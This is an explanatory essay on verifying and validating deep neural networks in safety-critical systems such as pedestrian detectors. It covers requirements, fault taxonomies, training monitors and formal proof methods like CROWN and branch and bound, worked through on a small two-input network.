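# Verification and validation of deep neural networks: methods centred on the network, and what they leave out of the system

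## What it means to verify and validate a neural network

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules that someone wrote. Engineers have built such networks to find pedestrians in camera images, help control aircraft and prevent mid-air collisions. A wrong output in these uses can injure people, so the makers have to show that the system is safe enough for the job before it goes into service. Gathering the evidence for this is called verification and validation (V&V).

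In safety engineering, verification checks that a network, or the system containing it, meets its stated requirements. Validation checks that the requirements are the right ones, so that a system that met them would be fit for its intended use. Suppose a carmaker requires a detector to find 99 per cent of the pedestrians in a fixed set of daylight street images. The carmaker verifies the detector by counting how many it finds. Even if it finds them all, the carmaker still has to validate the requirement by checking whether a car with such a detector can drive safely at dusk, or past someone in a wheelchair. According to Pullum, in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, an article for an online systems-engineering handbook, these high-level definitions do not change when a system contains AI.

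People who train networks use "validation" in another sense. They hold back part of their data, the validation set, and score the model on it during development to choose settings or decide when to stop training. *Establishing safety criteria for artificial neural networks* mentions cross-validation, which repeats this with different parts of the data held back, as an aid to choosing the stopping point. A good score shows that the model does well on data much like its training data. It doesn't show whether doing well on such data is what the car needs, so a safety engineer would count the score as at most a part of verification.

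Other writers also use the terms loosely. A writer for the electronics site All About Circuits applies "validation" to any testing or analysis meant to ensure that a trained network meets system requirements, which is verification. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, reserve "verification" for techniques that come with a provable guarantee and treat testing separately. Safety engineers use the word more broadly and count a test against a stated requirement as verification, though a weaker form than a proof.

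### A network small enough to work by hand

A network consists of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. One of the most popular is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

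A small example network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1. Two hidden neurons, which sit between the input and the output, compute h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and the output is y = h1 + h2. All the biases are zero, and all six weights equal 1 except the weight from x2 to h2, which is −1.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
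| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row both hidden neurons are active, in the middle row only h1 is, and in the bottom row neither is. Within each pattern the network is a linear formula, and switching between patterns lets a network with many neurons compute something complicated. A deep network does the same arithmetic with several hidden layers instead of one.

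A network's architecture is the number and size of its layers, how they connect and which activation functions they use. Training then sets the weights. The designers also choose settings that training does not adjust, called hyperparameters, such as the number of layers, the length of training and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). Some hyperparameters are visible in the finished network, but the learning rate does not appear in the formulas above, even though a different rate might have produced different weights.

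Architecture and weights together determine what the network does. If the weight from h2 to y changes from 1 to −1, so that y = h1 − h2, the output for the top row of the table drops from 1 to 0.5. The change also removes a guarantee that someone may have been relying on, that y never falls when x1 rises. With x2 at −0.5, raising x1 from 0 to 0.5 now takes y from −0.5 to −1. Because the architecture is the same, a reviewer who looked only at the layout of the layers would see no difference.

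### Why ordinary software checks do not carry over

When programmers write a braking routine, a reviewer can find the lines that implement the requirement "brake if the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance", and testers can check that their tests run every line and branch. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, includes both practices in its process. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, a review written with Swedish vehicle makers, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) conclude that neither source-code review nor exhaustive coverage testing applies to deep networks, which may have hundreds of millions of weights.

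The small network shows why, even with only six weights. Its guarantee that y never falls when x1 rises depends on all four weights on the two paths from x1 to y being positive. A reviewer can see that here, but checking signs this way fails on a network of useful size, where positive and negative weights mix on millions of paths. A tester also learns very little from line coverage, because the code that runs a network is much the same loop of multiplications and additions whatever the input, and a single image may execute nearly all of it.

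Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003) wrote *Verification and validation of neural networks* when the main safety-critical uses of these networks were flight controllers and nuclear plants. They pointed out that a neural network learns from data instead of being programmed. They judged that testing on data similar to the training data was good enough for most applications but insufficient for safety-critical ones. Such testing is even less adequate for networks that keep learning in service, because the network in use is no longer the one that was tested. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, point out that a network trained beforehand has fixed weights and behaves deterministically. This makes it possible to analyse the network before deployment.

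In a survey by Borg and colleagues in the summer of 2017, 29 of 49 respondents from safety-critical industries agreed that their organisation regarded V&V of machine-learning features as particularly challenging, and only 10 thought their organisation was well prepared. The sample was small, mostly European and self-selected, so the figures reflect how these respondents felt and may not represent their industries as a whole.

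### Writing a requirement down

Even with perfect checking tools, someone would have to supply the requirement, and nobody knows how to do that for the tasks that deep networks do best. A driver understands "recognise a pedestrian", but there is no known way to state it formally as a condition on the brightness values of a few million pixels. If there were, engineers could program the condition directly and would have less need of a network. Pullum cites a 2019 survey by Ishikawa and Yoshioka in which engineers named the lack of an oracle, meaning a way of telling what the right output is, among the main difficulties of machine learning. Borg and colleagues summarise a report for NASA's Langley Research Center that ranks writing a complete set of requirements as the hardest problem in certifying adaptive systems.

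Engineers can write down only partial requirements. *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (2023) gives the usual form of a formal property, which requires the output to lie in a stated region for every input in a stated set. A network satisfies a list of properties only if it satisfies each one, and an input that breaks a property is a counterexample.

The most studied property is local robustness. Fix an input x and a distance d. The property holds if the network assigns the same class to every input within distance d of x. Huang and colleagues put it as a condition on a region of inputs: there is one label that scores at least as high as every other label throughout the region. (The formula printed in their survey lets the label vary from input to input, a condition that every network meets trivially, since some label always scores highest. Their explanation in words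 gives the intended meaning.)

Suppose the small network's output y means "alarm" when it is at least 1 and "no alarm" otherwise, and we measure distance by the largest change in either input. At x1 = 0.8, x2 = 0, the output is 1.6, an alarm. Within distance 0.2 of this input, x1 is at least 0.6 and x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so both hidden neurons are active and y equals 2 × x1, which is at least 1.2. All of these infinitely many inputs give an alarm, so local robustness holds. At distance 0.4 it fails, because the input (0.4, 0) gives y = 0.8, which means "no alarm".

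Another kind of requirement is monotonicity, which means, for example, that a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. Regulation imposes it on credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, according to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026). The small network is monotone in x1 if, for any two inputs with the same x2, the one with the larger x1 has a y at least as large. The signs of the weights showed that this is true. The network is not monotone in x2, since moving from (0, −1) to (0, 0) raises x2 but lowers y from 1 to 0. Because showing a violation takes a pair of inputs, *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) treats monotonicity as a hyperproperty, a condition that compares several runs of the network. The 2026 paper shows that checking monotonicity is computationally as hard as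 certifying robustness, so the same solvers can be used for both, but it treats the two as different specifications.

The difference in meaning matters for validation. A lender may want monotonicity for its own sake, because a score that improved after a missed payment would be an obvious fault. Local robustness is mostly a proxy for agreement with a competent human. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that, since no formula captures human judgement, researchers approximate it by assuming that two inputs a very small distance apart deserve the same answer. That assumption is reasonable for tiny changes to pixels, but it covers only a small part of what recognising a pedestrian involves. A detector that labels a pedestrian "lamp post" under every small perturbation is still locally robust at that image.

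### How the early literature sorted the methods

Taylor and colleagues surveyed the techniques available in 2003 and, according to Zhang and Li, grouped them into five categories: automated testing and test data generation, run-time monitoring, formal methods, cross-validation, and visualisation. These are mostly the categories of conventional software assurance, with cross-validation added from machine learning. Zhang and Li chose to group techniques by purpose instead because, they argued, many traditional techniques no longer worked for neural networks.

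A NASA-funded book edited by Schumann and Liu in 2010 divided the work differently. Borg and colleagues report that it sorted approaches into seven groups: separating the network's algorithms from conventional source code, analysing the network's architecture, treating the network as a function approximator, tackling its opacity, assessing the learning algorithm, examining the choice and quality of training data, and monitoring the network while it runs.

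"Architecture-focused" covers more than that one group. It describes any method that examines the network itself, meaning its layers, neurons, weights and training settings, apart from the sensors, other software, people and surroundings. A check on the number of layers is architecture-focused. So are a proof about the function that the trained weights compute and a test that counts active neurons, because an analyst can do both without knowing what the network is connected to. Most methods in the two older lists are of this kind, and neither list has a separate heading for the surrounding system.

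### Where the network ends and the system begins

In a car that brakes for pedestrians, a camera takes pictures and a neural network, the detector, marks the people in each one. A tracker links the marks across pictures to follow each person, a planner decides whether to slow down, and the brakes act on the decision. Network-level evidence is about the detector alone, while system-level evidence is about the whole chain, together with the road and the people on it.

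An error in one part of this chain does not always cause an error in the next. At 15 metres a second, with 30 pictures a second, the car covers half a metre per picture. If the detector misses a pedestrian in a single picture, the tracker can carry the position over from the previous ones, and the miss has no effect. If the detector misses the pedestrian in twenty pictures in a row, the car travels ten metres before the planner has anything to react to. An error rate averaged over thousands of unconnected images may not distinguish these two cases. The car can also hit someone even if the detector's output is correct for every picture it receives, because the camera points too high, the tracker has merged two people into one, or the planner assumed a dry road.

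False alarms can also be dangerous. In workshops run by Borg and colleagues, the recurring example was a detector for animals on the road, where a miss risks hitting the animal and a false alarm risks sudden braking and a collision from behind. How much each error matters depends on the traffic, and the network's weights contain no information about that. The participants also asked whether training data from a car's camera would work for a truck, whose camera can sit higher. If the same network were used in the truck, every theorem about its weights would still be true, but it would receive different images.

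The review states that safety is a property of the system, not of a component. Pullum's practical version is to treat the AI element as a subsystem and carry out V&V on both it and its interfaces with the rest of the system. An older project, the Neural Computing Research Group's *Validation and Verification of Neural Network Systems* at Aston University, backed by Lloyd's Register and British Aerospace, had already identified a network's effect on the surrounding system as something to assess and quantify. Researchers have been slow to follow. Among the 64 papers that Borg and colleagues traced, none of the proposed solutions addressed requirements specification or the integration of learned with conventional components. Those papers run only to about 2017, and later work has filled some of the gap, but validation has to cover both requirements and integration.

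No single technique covers everything from a network's weights to a vehicle's behaviour on the road. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) observe in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* that most safety mechanisms target one weakness of a network. A safety argument for a complex system will therefore usually need several mechanisms. The available evidence includes checks on the architecture and training settings, proofs about the trained network, tests guided by the activity of its neurons, statistics from sampled inputs, analysis and simulation of the whole system, records of operation, and the safety arguments that tie these together. A safety engineer needs to know what each kind of evidence shows about the network and what, if anything, it shows about the system in which the network runs.

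## Checks on the architecture and training settings

The developers of a pedestrian detector make dozens of decisions before training begins, including its architecture and hyperparameters, such as the number of epochs (passes through all the training data). The earliest V&V evidence comes from checking these decisions, which can affect accuracy considerably. In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues quote a developer who found that changing the learning rate by a factor of ten or a hundred altered accuracy by as much as 10 to 15 per cent.

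### How developers choose the settings

No formula gives the right architecture or training settings, so developers usually start from an architecture that worked on a similar task and then search for better settings. They may train a network for every combination of a few values per setting, try random combinations, or have a program choose each new combination based on the results so far. They score each candidate on held-out data and keep the best one. To test whether the network needs a particular component, they remove it, retrain and compare the scores, which is called ablation.

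An ablation gives reviewers a reason for a design choice, but that reason is only as reliable as the score used to judge the result. If removing a layer leaves average accuracy unchanged, the layer may still matter for the few images that contain wheelchairs. Removing one part at a time can also mislead when two parts do the same job, because each looks unnecessary while the other is present, and the network fails only when both are removed.

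Repeated tuning creates a further problem, because the best score in a long search is partly luck. Suppose a team trains 100 candidate detectors, each of which would find 90 per cent of pedestrians in the long run, and scores them all on 1,000 held-out pedestrians. The scores would vary by chance around 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. If the candidates' errors were independent, the highest score would be on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the team would report about 92.4 per cent for a detector that finds 90 per cent. Real candidates share many of their mistakes, which makes the gap smaller, but the highest score still tends to overstate the detector's performance.

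The usual remedy is to keep a separate test set and score the chosen network on it once. If the team returns to tuning because the score is disappointing, the test set becomes another validation set. An assessor therefore needs to know the final score, how many candidates the team tried and how often it looked at the test data.

### What goes wrong in practice

To find out which mistakes developers make, Humbatova and colleagues read 1,059 items about programs built with TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, the three most popular deep-learning libraries. The items were 477 Stack Overflow discussions and 582 bug reports and code changes from GitHub. At least two of them looked for the root cause of each item. After setting aside ordinary programming errors and irrelevant items, they had 149 faults specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners added 226 more. The team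 grouped the faults from the bottom up into 92 types in five categories.

| Category | Stack Overflow and GitHub | Interviews | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 37 | 160 | 197 | 53% |
| Model (architecture and layers) | 29 | 45 | 74 | 20% |
| Tensors and inputs (arrays of the wrong shape, type or format) | 53 | 20 | 73 | 19% |
| Programming interface of the library | 20 | 0 | 20 | 5% |
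| Use of graphics processors | 10 | 1 | 11 | 3% |

The training category includes faults related to data. Poor training data accounts for 62 faults and missing or wrong preprocessing for 50, together 30 per cent of all faults. Hyperparameters account for 36, or about a tenth of the total.

The two kinds of source yielded very different faults. Of the 62 faults in the quality of training data, 60 came from the interviews. A programmer whose arrays don't fit together gets an error message and can post it online, but having too few pictures of cyclists produces no error message. The table counts mentions, so it doesn't show how often each fault occurs in working systems. In a follow-up survey of 21 other developers, however, 95 per cent had met problems with training data, and 61 per cent of those rated them critical. Only 24 per cent of the developers surveyed had met a missing, redundant or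 wrong layer.

The faults that matter most for safety are those that don't stop the program from running, because they could go unnoticed and reach a vehicle, whereas a developer has to fix a crash before the product can ship. One interviewee had loaded data with the channels (for a colour image, its red, green and blue values) in the wrong position, and the program still ran without reporting an error.

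All five categories concern how the network is built and trained. None covers a wrong requirement, or a camera mounted higher on a truck than it was on the car that collected the data. A developer using the taxonomy as a checklist, as its makers suggest, would have to look for those problems separately.

### Checking the design before training

*Automatic Fault Detection for Deep Learning Programs Using Graph Transformations* (Nikanjam, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2021) describes NeuraLint, a static checker that examines TensorFlow or Keras programs without running them.

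NeuraLint first converts the source code into a graph, line by line. It stores the value of each variable the code sets. For each layer the code adds, NeuraLint creates a node that records the layer's type and size, and links it to the previous layer's node. Other nodes represent the loss function, which measures the error that training is meant to reduce, and the optimiser, which adjusts the weights. NeuraLint also computes the shape of the data passed between layers.

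NeuraLint then checks the graph against 23 rules. Each rule is a pattern that appears only in a faulty graph. The pattern for redundant activation functions, for example, is a layer with weights followed by two activation functions, with no other such layer in between. Wherever a pattern matches, NeuraLint attaches a fault code to the layer. When no more patterns match, it collects the codes into a report for the developer.

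Some rules detect definite errors, such as using softmax on a single output. Softmax turns output scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. With only one score z, it gives e^z / e^z, which is 1 for every input, so the network cannot learn anything. Another error is giving all the weights the same starting value. If all six weights of the small network in the previous section started at 0.5, h1 and h2 would compute the same number and receive the same correction at every step, so the network would in effect have one hidden neuron.

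Nine of the rules express design conventions. Nikanjam and colleagues give the example of a program from Stack Overflow that sorted pictures of apples and oranges with low accuracy. It combined softmax with a loss function meant for a different kind of output, which is an error. It also used fewer filters, the small pattern detectors that a network slides across an image, in each successive layer (224, then 55, then 13). Successful image networks usually add filters from layer to layer. Breaking a convention like this is a reason to recheck the design, but the network may still work well.

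On 34 real faulty programs, NeuraLint found 31 of the 44 known problems, or 70.5 per cent. It found 26 of the 34 problems in programs from Stack Overflow but 5 of the 10 in programs from GitHub. It also reported 33 problems that nobody had mentioned, and two of the researchers checked its reports by hand and found no false alarms. These figures favour the tool because the researchers chose programs with the kinds of fault that its rules cover.

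Nikanjam and colleagues estimate that those kinds make up 51.7 per cent of the faults in the taxonomy, counting only faults from Stack Overflow and GitHub. With the interviews included, the same categories contain 152 of the 375 faults, about 41 per cent. A checker that found 70 per cent of these 152 would find fewer than a third of all the faults in the taxonomy. It would miss bad data and unsuitable learning rates, among other faults, because the program text does not show whether a learning rate of 0.01 is too high for a particular set of images.

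### Watching the network train

Problems of this kind often appear during training. At each step, the training program passes a batch of examples through the network and measures the loss. It then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

To compute the gradient for an early layer, the program multiplies factors from all the later layers. The sigmoid, an older activation function, has a slope of at most 0.25. In a chain of ten sigmoid neurons with weights of 1, the gradient shrinks by a factor of at least 4^10, or about a million, by the time it reaches the start. The early weights then hardly change, which engineers call the vanishing-gradient problem. If the factors are larger than 1, the gradient can instead explode.

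Neurons that use ReLU can also die. Suppose training pushes the bias of h2 in the small network to −3, so that h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2 − 3). Since x1 − x2 is never more than 2, h2 and its gradient are zero for every input. Further training on these inputs therefore cannot revive it.

*AUTOTRAINER* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues) presents a monitor that records the loss, accuracy and gradients during training and checks them against a rule for each of five problems. When it detects a problem, AutoTrainer applies a repair, continues training and checks again. If the problem persists, it applies the next repair on its list. In the table, batch normalisation means rescaling the values in a layer to a standard range.

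| Problem | Sign | Repairs, in default order | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing gradients | Gradients shrink towards the input and are almost zero there | Change activation function; add batch normalisation | 45 of 48 |
| Exploding gradients | Gradients grow towards the input or overflow | Change activation function; add batch normalisation; cap the gradients | 50 of 54 |
| Dead neurons | A large share of neurons have zero gradient | Change activation function; add batch normalisation; change starting weights | 24 of 24 |
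| Oscillating loss | Large swings are frequent | Change optimiser; learning rate; batch size; starting weights | 30 of 30 |
| Slow convergence | Accuracy hardly changes between iterations | Change optimiser; learning rate; starting weights | 160 of 160 |

AutoTrainer reports gradient problems and dead neurons only if accuracy is also still low. Someone has to choose the thresholds, and *DREAM* (2024), which describes a tool for repairing automated searches for network designs, gives typical values. It counts gradients as vanishing when the ratio of the gradient at the input layer to that at the output layer falls below 0.001, and as exploding when the ratio exceeds 70. It diagnoses dead neurons when 70 per cent of all neurons have zero gradient.

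Zhang and colleagues tried AutoTrainer on 495 models, of which 262 had 316 problems between them. They report that it detected every problem, raised no false alarms and repaired 309 of the 316. The repaired models' average accuracy rose from 32 to 80 per cent. *An Automated Monitoring and Repairing System for DNN Training* extends the tool to eight types of problem and 701 models. It again reports perfect detection, and says the tool fixed 98.42 per cent of the problems.

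The perfect detection rate excludes runs in which the problem stayed hidden, because the researchers repeated the training of each faulty model until its problem appeared. They counted a model as repaired when the symptom went away, though in a few models accuracy fell slightly after the repair. The monitor detects only problems that disturb training, so it misses wrongly labelled images if the network learns smoothly from them.

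An alarm can also point to the wrong cause. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) describes a check for excessive regularisation, which raises an alarm when the gradient from the penalty that keeps weights small is much larger than the gradient from the data. In one network the alarm fired repeatedly because the gradient from the data had vanished to exactly zero. The penalty was harmless, so a developer who trusted the alarm would have adjusted the wrong setting.

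Automatic repair makes it harder to document how a network was trained. According to *Repairing DNN Architecture* (2023), AutoTrainer applies a repair to the already trained model and continues from there. The final weights then depend on both the original and the repaired settings. An assessor who received only the final settings could not reproduce the network, which is awkward where a regulator wants training choices documented.

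### How the tools perform in other hands

The people who built the tools reported most of these detection rates. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) compared four tools on one set of real and artificial faults. DeepFD, which uses machine learning to diagnose faults, was the most effective. NeuraLint and UMLAUT came next, and DeepDiagnosis did relatively poorly. All four found some of the faults but fell well short of the best possible result.

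The comparison may slightly underrate the tools. A faulty network often has several good fixes, and a tool gets no credit for pointing to one the benchmark doesn't list. When the researchers accepted alternative fixes that worked equally well, every tool's score improved, in some cases substantially.

A larger difficulty is that many of the "real" faults used to test such tools are doubtful. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, examined 490 faults from five published collections and found 305 suitable for study. They checked whether the faulty code, the fix and the training data matched the original report, and whether the data were realistic. Only 47 of the 305 (15.4 per cent) passed every check. After relaxing the data conditions for faults in array shapes, where the data matter less, they tried to reproduce 90 faults and succeeded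 with 49.

Jahangirova and colleagues could not check the faults in the test sets used to evaluate NeuraLint and AutoTrainer. The NeuraLint set contained no corrected versions of the programs, and the AutoTrainer set did not identify the source of each model. The published detection rates for both tools, which are based on these faults, may still be right.

*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) applied a similar filter to DeepFD's benchmark. Only 9 of the benchmark's 58 faulty models passed, all from Stack Overflow. Seven of those had two or more types of fault, so a tool that found only one fault would leave others in the program.

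Relying on Stack Overflow limits these evaluations in another way. Several of the site's most active answerers told Humbatova and colleagues that its questions do not fully represent the problems of working developers, and one said most were beginners' questions. The evaluations therefore show little about how many mistakes a tool would find in the work of experienced engineers at a supplier of braking systems.

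### The same settings can produce different networks

Even a perfect check of the settings would not fully check the trained network, because the settings do not determine its weights. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so the same settings with a different seed give a different network.

Training runs with the same settings can differ widely in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a 34-layer network 100 times to recognise handwritten digits, using the same settings each time. In 80 runs many of its neurons died, and accuracy averaged 11 per cent, compared with 85 per cent in the other 20. That network was unusually fragile, but *How Do Injected Bugs Affect Deep Learning?* cites an experiment by Pham and colleagues with six popular networks, in which identical training runs differed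 in accuracy by around 10 per cent.

Differences in accuracy are easy to see. A more serious problem for V&V is when the networks score alike on the held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. For example, the small network computes y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2). A second network with the same architecture but zero weights on x2 computes y = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x1). Both networks output exactly 2 × x1 whenever x1 is positive and x2 lies between −x1 and x1.

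If every training and test example comes from that region, no score computed on those examples can distinguish the two networks. At (0.4, 0.8), outside the region, the first network outputs 1.2 and the second 0.8, so with an alarm threshold of 1, only the first raises an alarm. NeuraLint would build the same graph for both networks, and AutoTrainer would report no problems if both trained smoothly.

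D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The training procedure and the test score do not specify the behaviour that the developers want, and many different networks satisfy both. The researchers looked for the effect in networks of practical size, including ones for image recognition, medical imaging and language. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed. The copies had almost the same accuracy on the usual test images. The researchers then stress-tested them on the published collections ImageNet-C, which contains artificially degraded photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The copies' accuracies varied more on these images, especially on some kinds of degraded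 image. Networks that detected eye disease from retinal photographs also scored alike on the standard test but differed more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data.

The study shows that correct settings and a good held-out score are not enough evidence that a network will behave acceptably in new conditions. It does not show that every network has such hidden differences, and its results depend on which stress tests the researchers chose. Checks on the architecture and training can establish that developers built and trained the network as they intended, but not that it will brake for someone at dusk. They are still worth making, because a mistake found before training does far less harm than one found on the road.

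A carmaker's evidence about a detector's behaviour therefore applies only to one set of trained weights. If its engineers retrain the detector with the same code and data but a new seed, they have a new network and must test it again. They can also use this variation by training several copies and comparing them on images taken at dusk, in rain or from a higher camera. Where the copies disagree, the data and the test score did not determine the behaviour, and the engineers probably still need to write a requirement for it.

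## How proofs about a trained network work

A proof about a network has to cover every input in a stated set, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone tried. A verifier, the program that looks for such proofs, can't run the network on each input in turn because there are too many. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a 784-pixel picture of a handwritten digit. Even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be 2^784 possible pictures, a number with 237 digits. A verifier therefore calculates with whole sets of inputs at once.

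The small network from the first section can show how such a proof works. Singh and colleagues use the same two hidden neurons to introduce their own method. The neurons are h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2), where z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, and the output is y = h1 + h2. Suppose the device receiving y can tolerate values up to 2.5. We then need to prove that y is at most 2.5 for every allowed input.

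### Intervals

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, replaces each number in the calculation with a range. Since x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1, z1 and z2 both lie between −2 and 2. After ReLU, h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2, so y lies between 0 and 4. Interval arithmetic is a form of bound propagation, in which a verifier computes, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each neuron's value.

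The result is correct but useless here, because 4 is more than 2.5. The neuron h1 reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1), and h2 reaches 2 only at (1, −1). No input produces both values, but interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent. In a deep network the ranges usually get looser from layer to layer, because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

### Straight lines

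A verifier can get a tighter bound by recording how each neuron depends on the inputs. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is at most 0.5z + 1, the straight line joining the two ends of its graph. So h1 is at most 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1, and h2 is at most 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1. Adding these bounds cancels x2, so y is at most x1 + 2. Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 3. This is closer to the true maximum than 4, but still too high to prove the property.

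The same idea, called a linear relaxation, works for any ReLU neuron whose input z lies between known bounds l and u. If l is at least 0, the output is exactly z. If u is at most 0, the output is exactly 0. Verification researchers call such neurons stable, and they cost no precision. An unstable neuron has l below 0 and u above 0, and for it the verifier uses

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

With l = −2 and u = 2, the line is 0.5z + 1. It is furthest from ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −lu / (u − l). This gap is 1 for the range from −2 to 2, but less than 0.1 for the range from −0.1 to 2. Tight ranges early in the network therefore help keep the bounds tight in every later layer.

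The verifier also needs a line below ReLU, and az works for any slope a between 0 and 1. To bound a deep network's output from above, the verifier works backwards from the output. It first writes the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. It then replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line. This gives a weighted sum of the neurons one layer earlier, and the verifier repeats the step until only the inputs remain. Finally, it substitutes the largest value of each input that has a positive weight and the smallest value of each input that has a negative weight.

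If the weight from h2 to y were −1, for example, the output would be h1 − h2, and an upper bound on it would require a lower bound on h2. With slope 0, the lower line gives only h2 ≥ 0, so the output is at most 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1, which is at most 2. The bound is exact here, since the output at (1, 1) is 2.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues call their version of this procedure CROWN (*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, 2018). Singh and colleagues built a very similar one into their verifier, DeepPoly. Both need l and u for every hidden neuron before they can draw its lines, so they run the backward calculation for each layer in turn, starting with the first. For a network with m layers of n neurons each, CROWN's running time grows in proportion to m²n³, so doubling the width of the layers makes it take about eight times as long. Zhang and colleagues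 report that CROWN can handle a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. It also covers smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, using tangents and chords of the curve as the bounding lines.

### Choosing the slopes

Both 0 and z are valid lower bounds for a neuron, but DeepPoly keeps only one lower line. Singh and colleagues explain that keeping both would double the number of combinations with each neuron in a sum. DeepPoly and CROWN both choose slope 0 or slope 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the line and ReLU.

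In the small network the two areas are equal, and the methods use different slopes when there is a tie. For a lower bound on y, DeepPoly uses slope 0, which gives y ≥ 0, the true minimum. CROWN uses slope 1, which gives y ≥ 2 × x1 and so only shows that y is at least −2. Slope 1 is better if only inputs with x1 of at least 0.5 are considered, because it then gives y ≥ 1, which is exact, while slope 0 still gives y ≥ 0.

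The best slope depends on the question, so later verifiers search for it. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights. If both neurons in the small network have slope a, the lower bound on y over the whole input range is −2a, and each step of the search moves a towards 0, which raises the bound. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without making the proof unsound.

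This doesn't help prove that y is at most 2.5. That proof uses only the upper lines, and no straight line that stays on or above ReLU from −2 to 2 can go below 0.5z + 1 anywhere in that range.

### Splitting into cases

ReLU is a straight line on each side of zero, so the network becomes a simple formula once the signs of z1 and z2 are known.

| z1 | z2 | Formula for y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
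| At least 0 | At least 0 | 2 × x1 | 2 |
| At least 0 | At most 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| At most 0 | At least 0 | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| At most 0 | At most 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every allowed input belongs to at least one row, so y never exceeds 2. The input (1, 0) gives exactly 2, so 2 is the true maximum and the property holds with a margin of 0.5.

Listing every case works for two neurons. With 300 there could be 2^300 combinations of signs, or about 2 × 10^90. Verifiers avoid most of them by branch and bound, which splits a problem only when its bound is too loose to settle it. On the small network it goes like this:

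1. The verifier computes the linear bound for the whole problem. It is 3, so the question is open, and the verifier splits on the sign of z1.
2. If z1 is at most 0, then h1 is 0 and y equals h2, which is at most 2. This case is finished, and the sign of z2 doesn't matter.
3. If z1 is at least 0, then h1 is exactly x1 + x2. With the upper line for h2, y is at most 1.5 × x1 + 0.5 × x2 + 1, which can still reach 3. The verifier splits this case on the sign of z2.
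4. If z2 is at most 0, y is x1 + x2, and if z2 is at least 0, y is 2 × x1. Both are at most 2.

The verifier finishes with three cases instead of the four in the table. The reduction depends on the property as well as the network. To prove that y is at most 3.5, the verifier would not have to split at all.

The verifier could also split the inputs instead of the neurons. If it halves the range of x2 at 0 and recomputes the lines, the bound on each half is 8/3, or about 2.67, which is still too high. On quarters of the range the bound is at most 2.4, so four pieces complete the proof. Singh and colleagues split a range of rotation angles into small pieces and proved for each piece that a digit classifier gives the same answer when the picture rotates. Splitting inputs suits questions with a few varying quantities, such as an angle. It is impractical when pixels vary separately, because halving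 the range of each of 784 pixels gives 2^784 pieces.

Branch and bound on neurons is practical partly because most neurons are stable, meaning always active or always inactive, when the input set is small. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, studied a digit classifier with 48,064 ReLU neurons and let each pixel change by up to a tenth of the full brightness scale. For a typical picture, only about 312 neurons were not stable. Even 312 neurons allow far too many combinations to list, so a verifier still depends on bounds that settle most cases early.

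Each split can also make other neurons stable. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes VeriStable, a verifier that looks for such neurons after every split. In the paper's worked example, a network with four hidden neurons, tighter bounds show before any split that one neuron is always active, which cuts the possible patterns from 16 to 8. When VeriStable then splits another neuron, the bounds settle the inactive case at once, and the verifier records that it needs to consider only the active case from then on. Duong and colleagues report that VeriStable solved 12 times as many problems as the verifier they had extended, though their tests included a new set of problems that they had designed to be hard.

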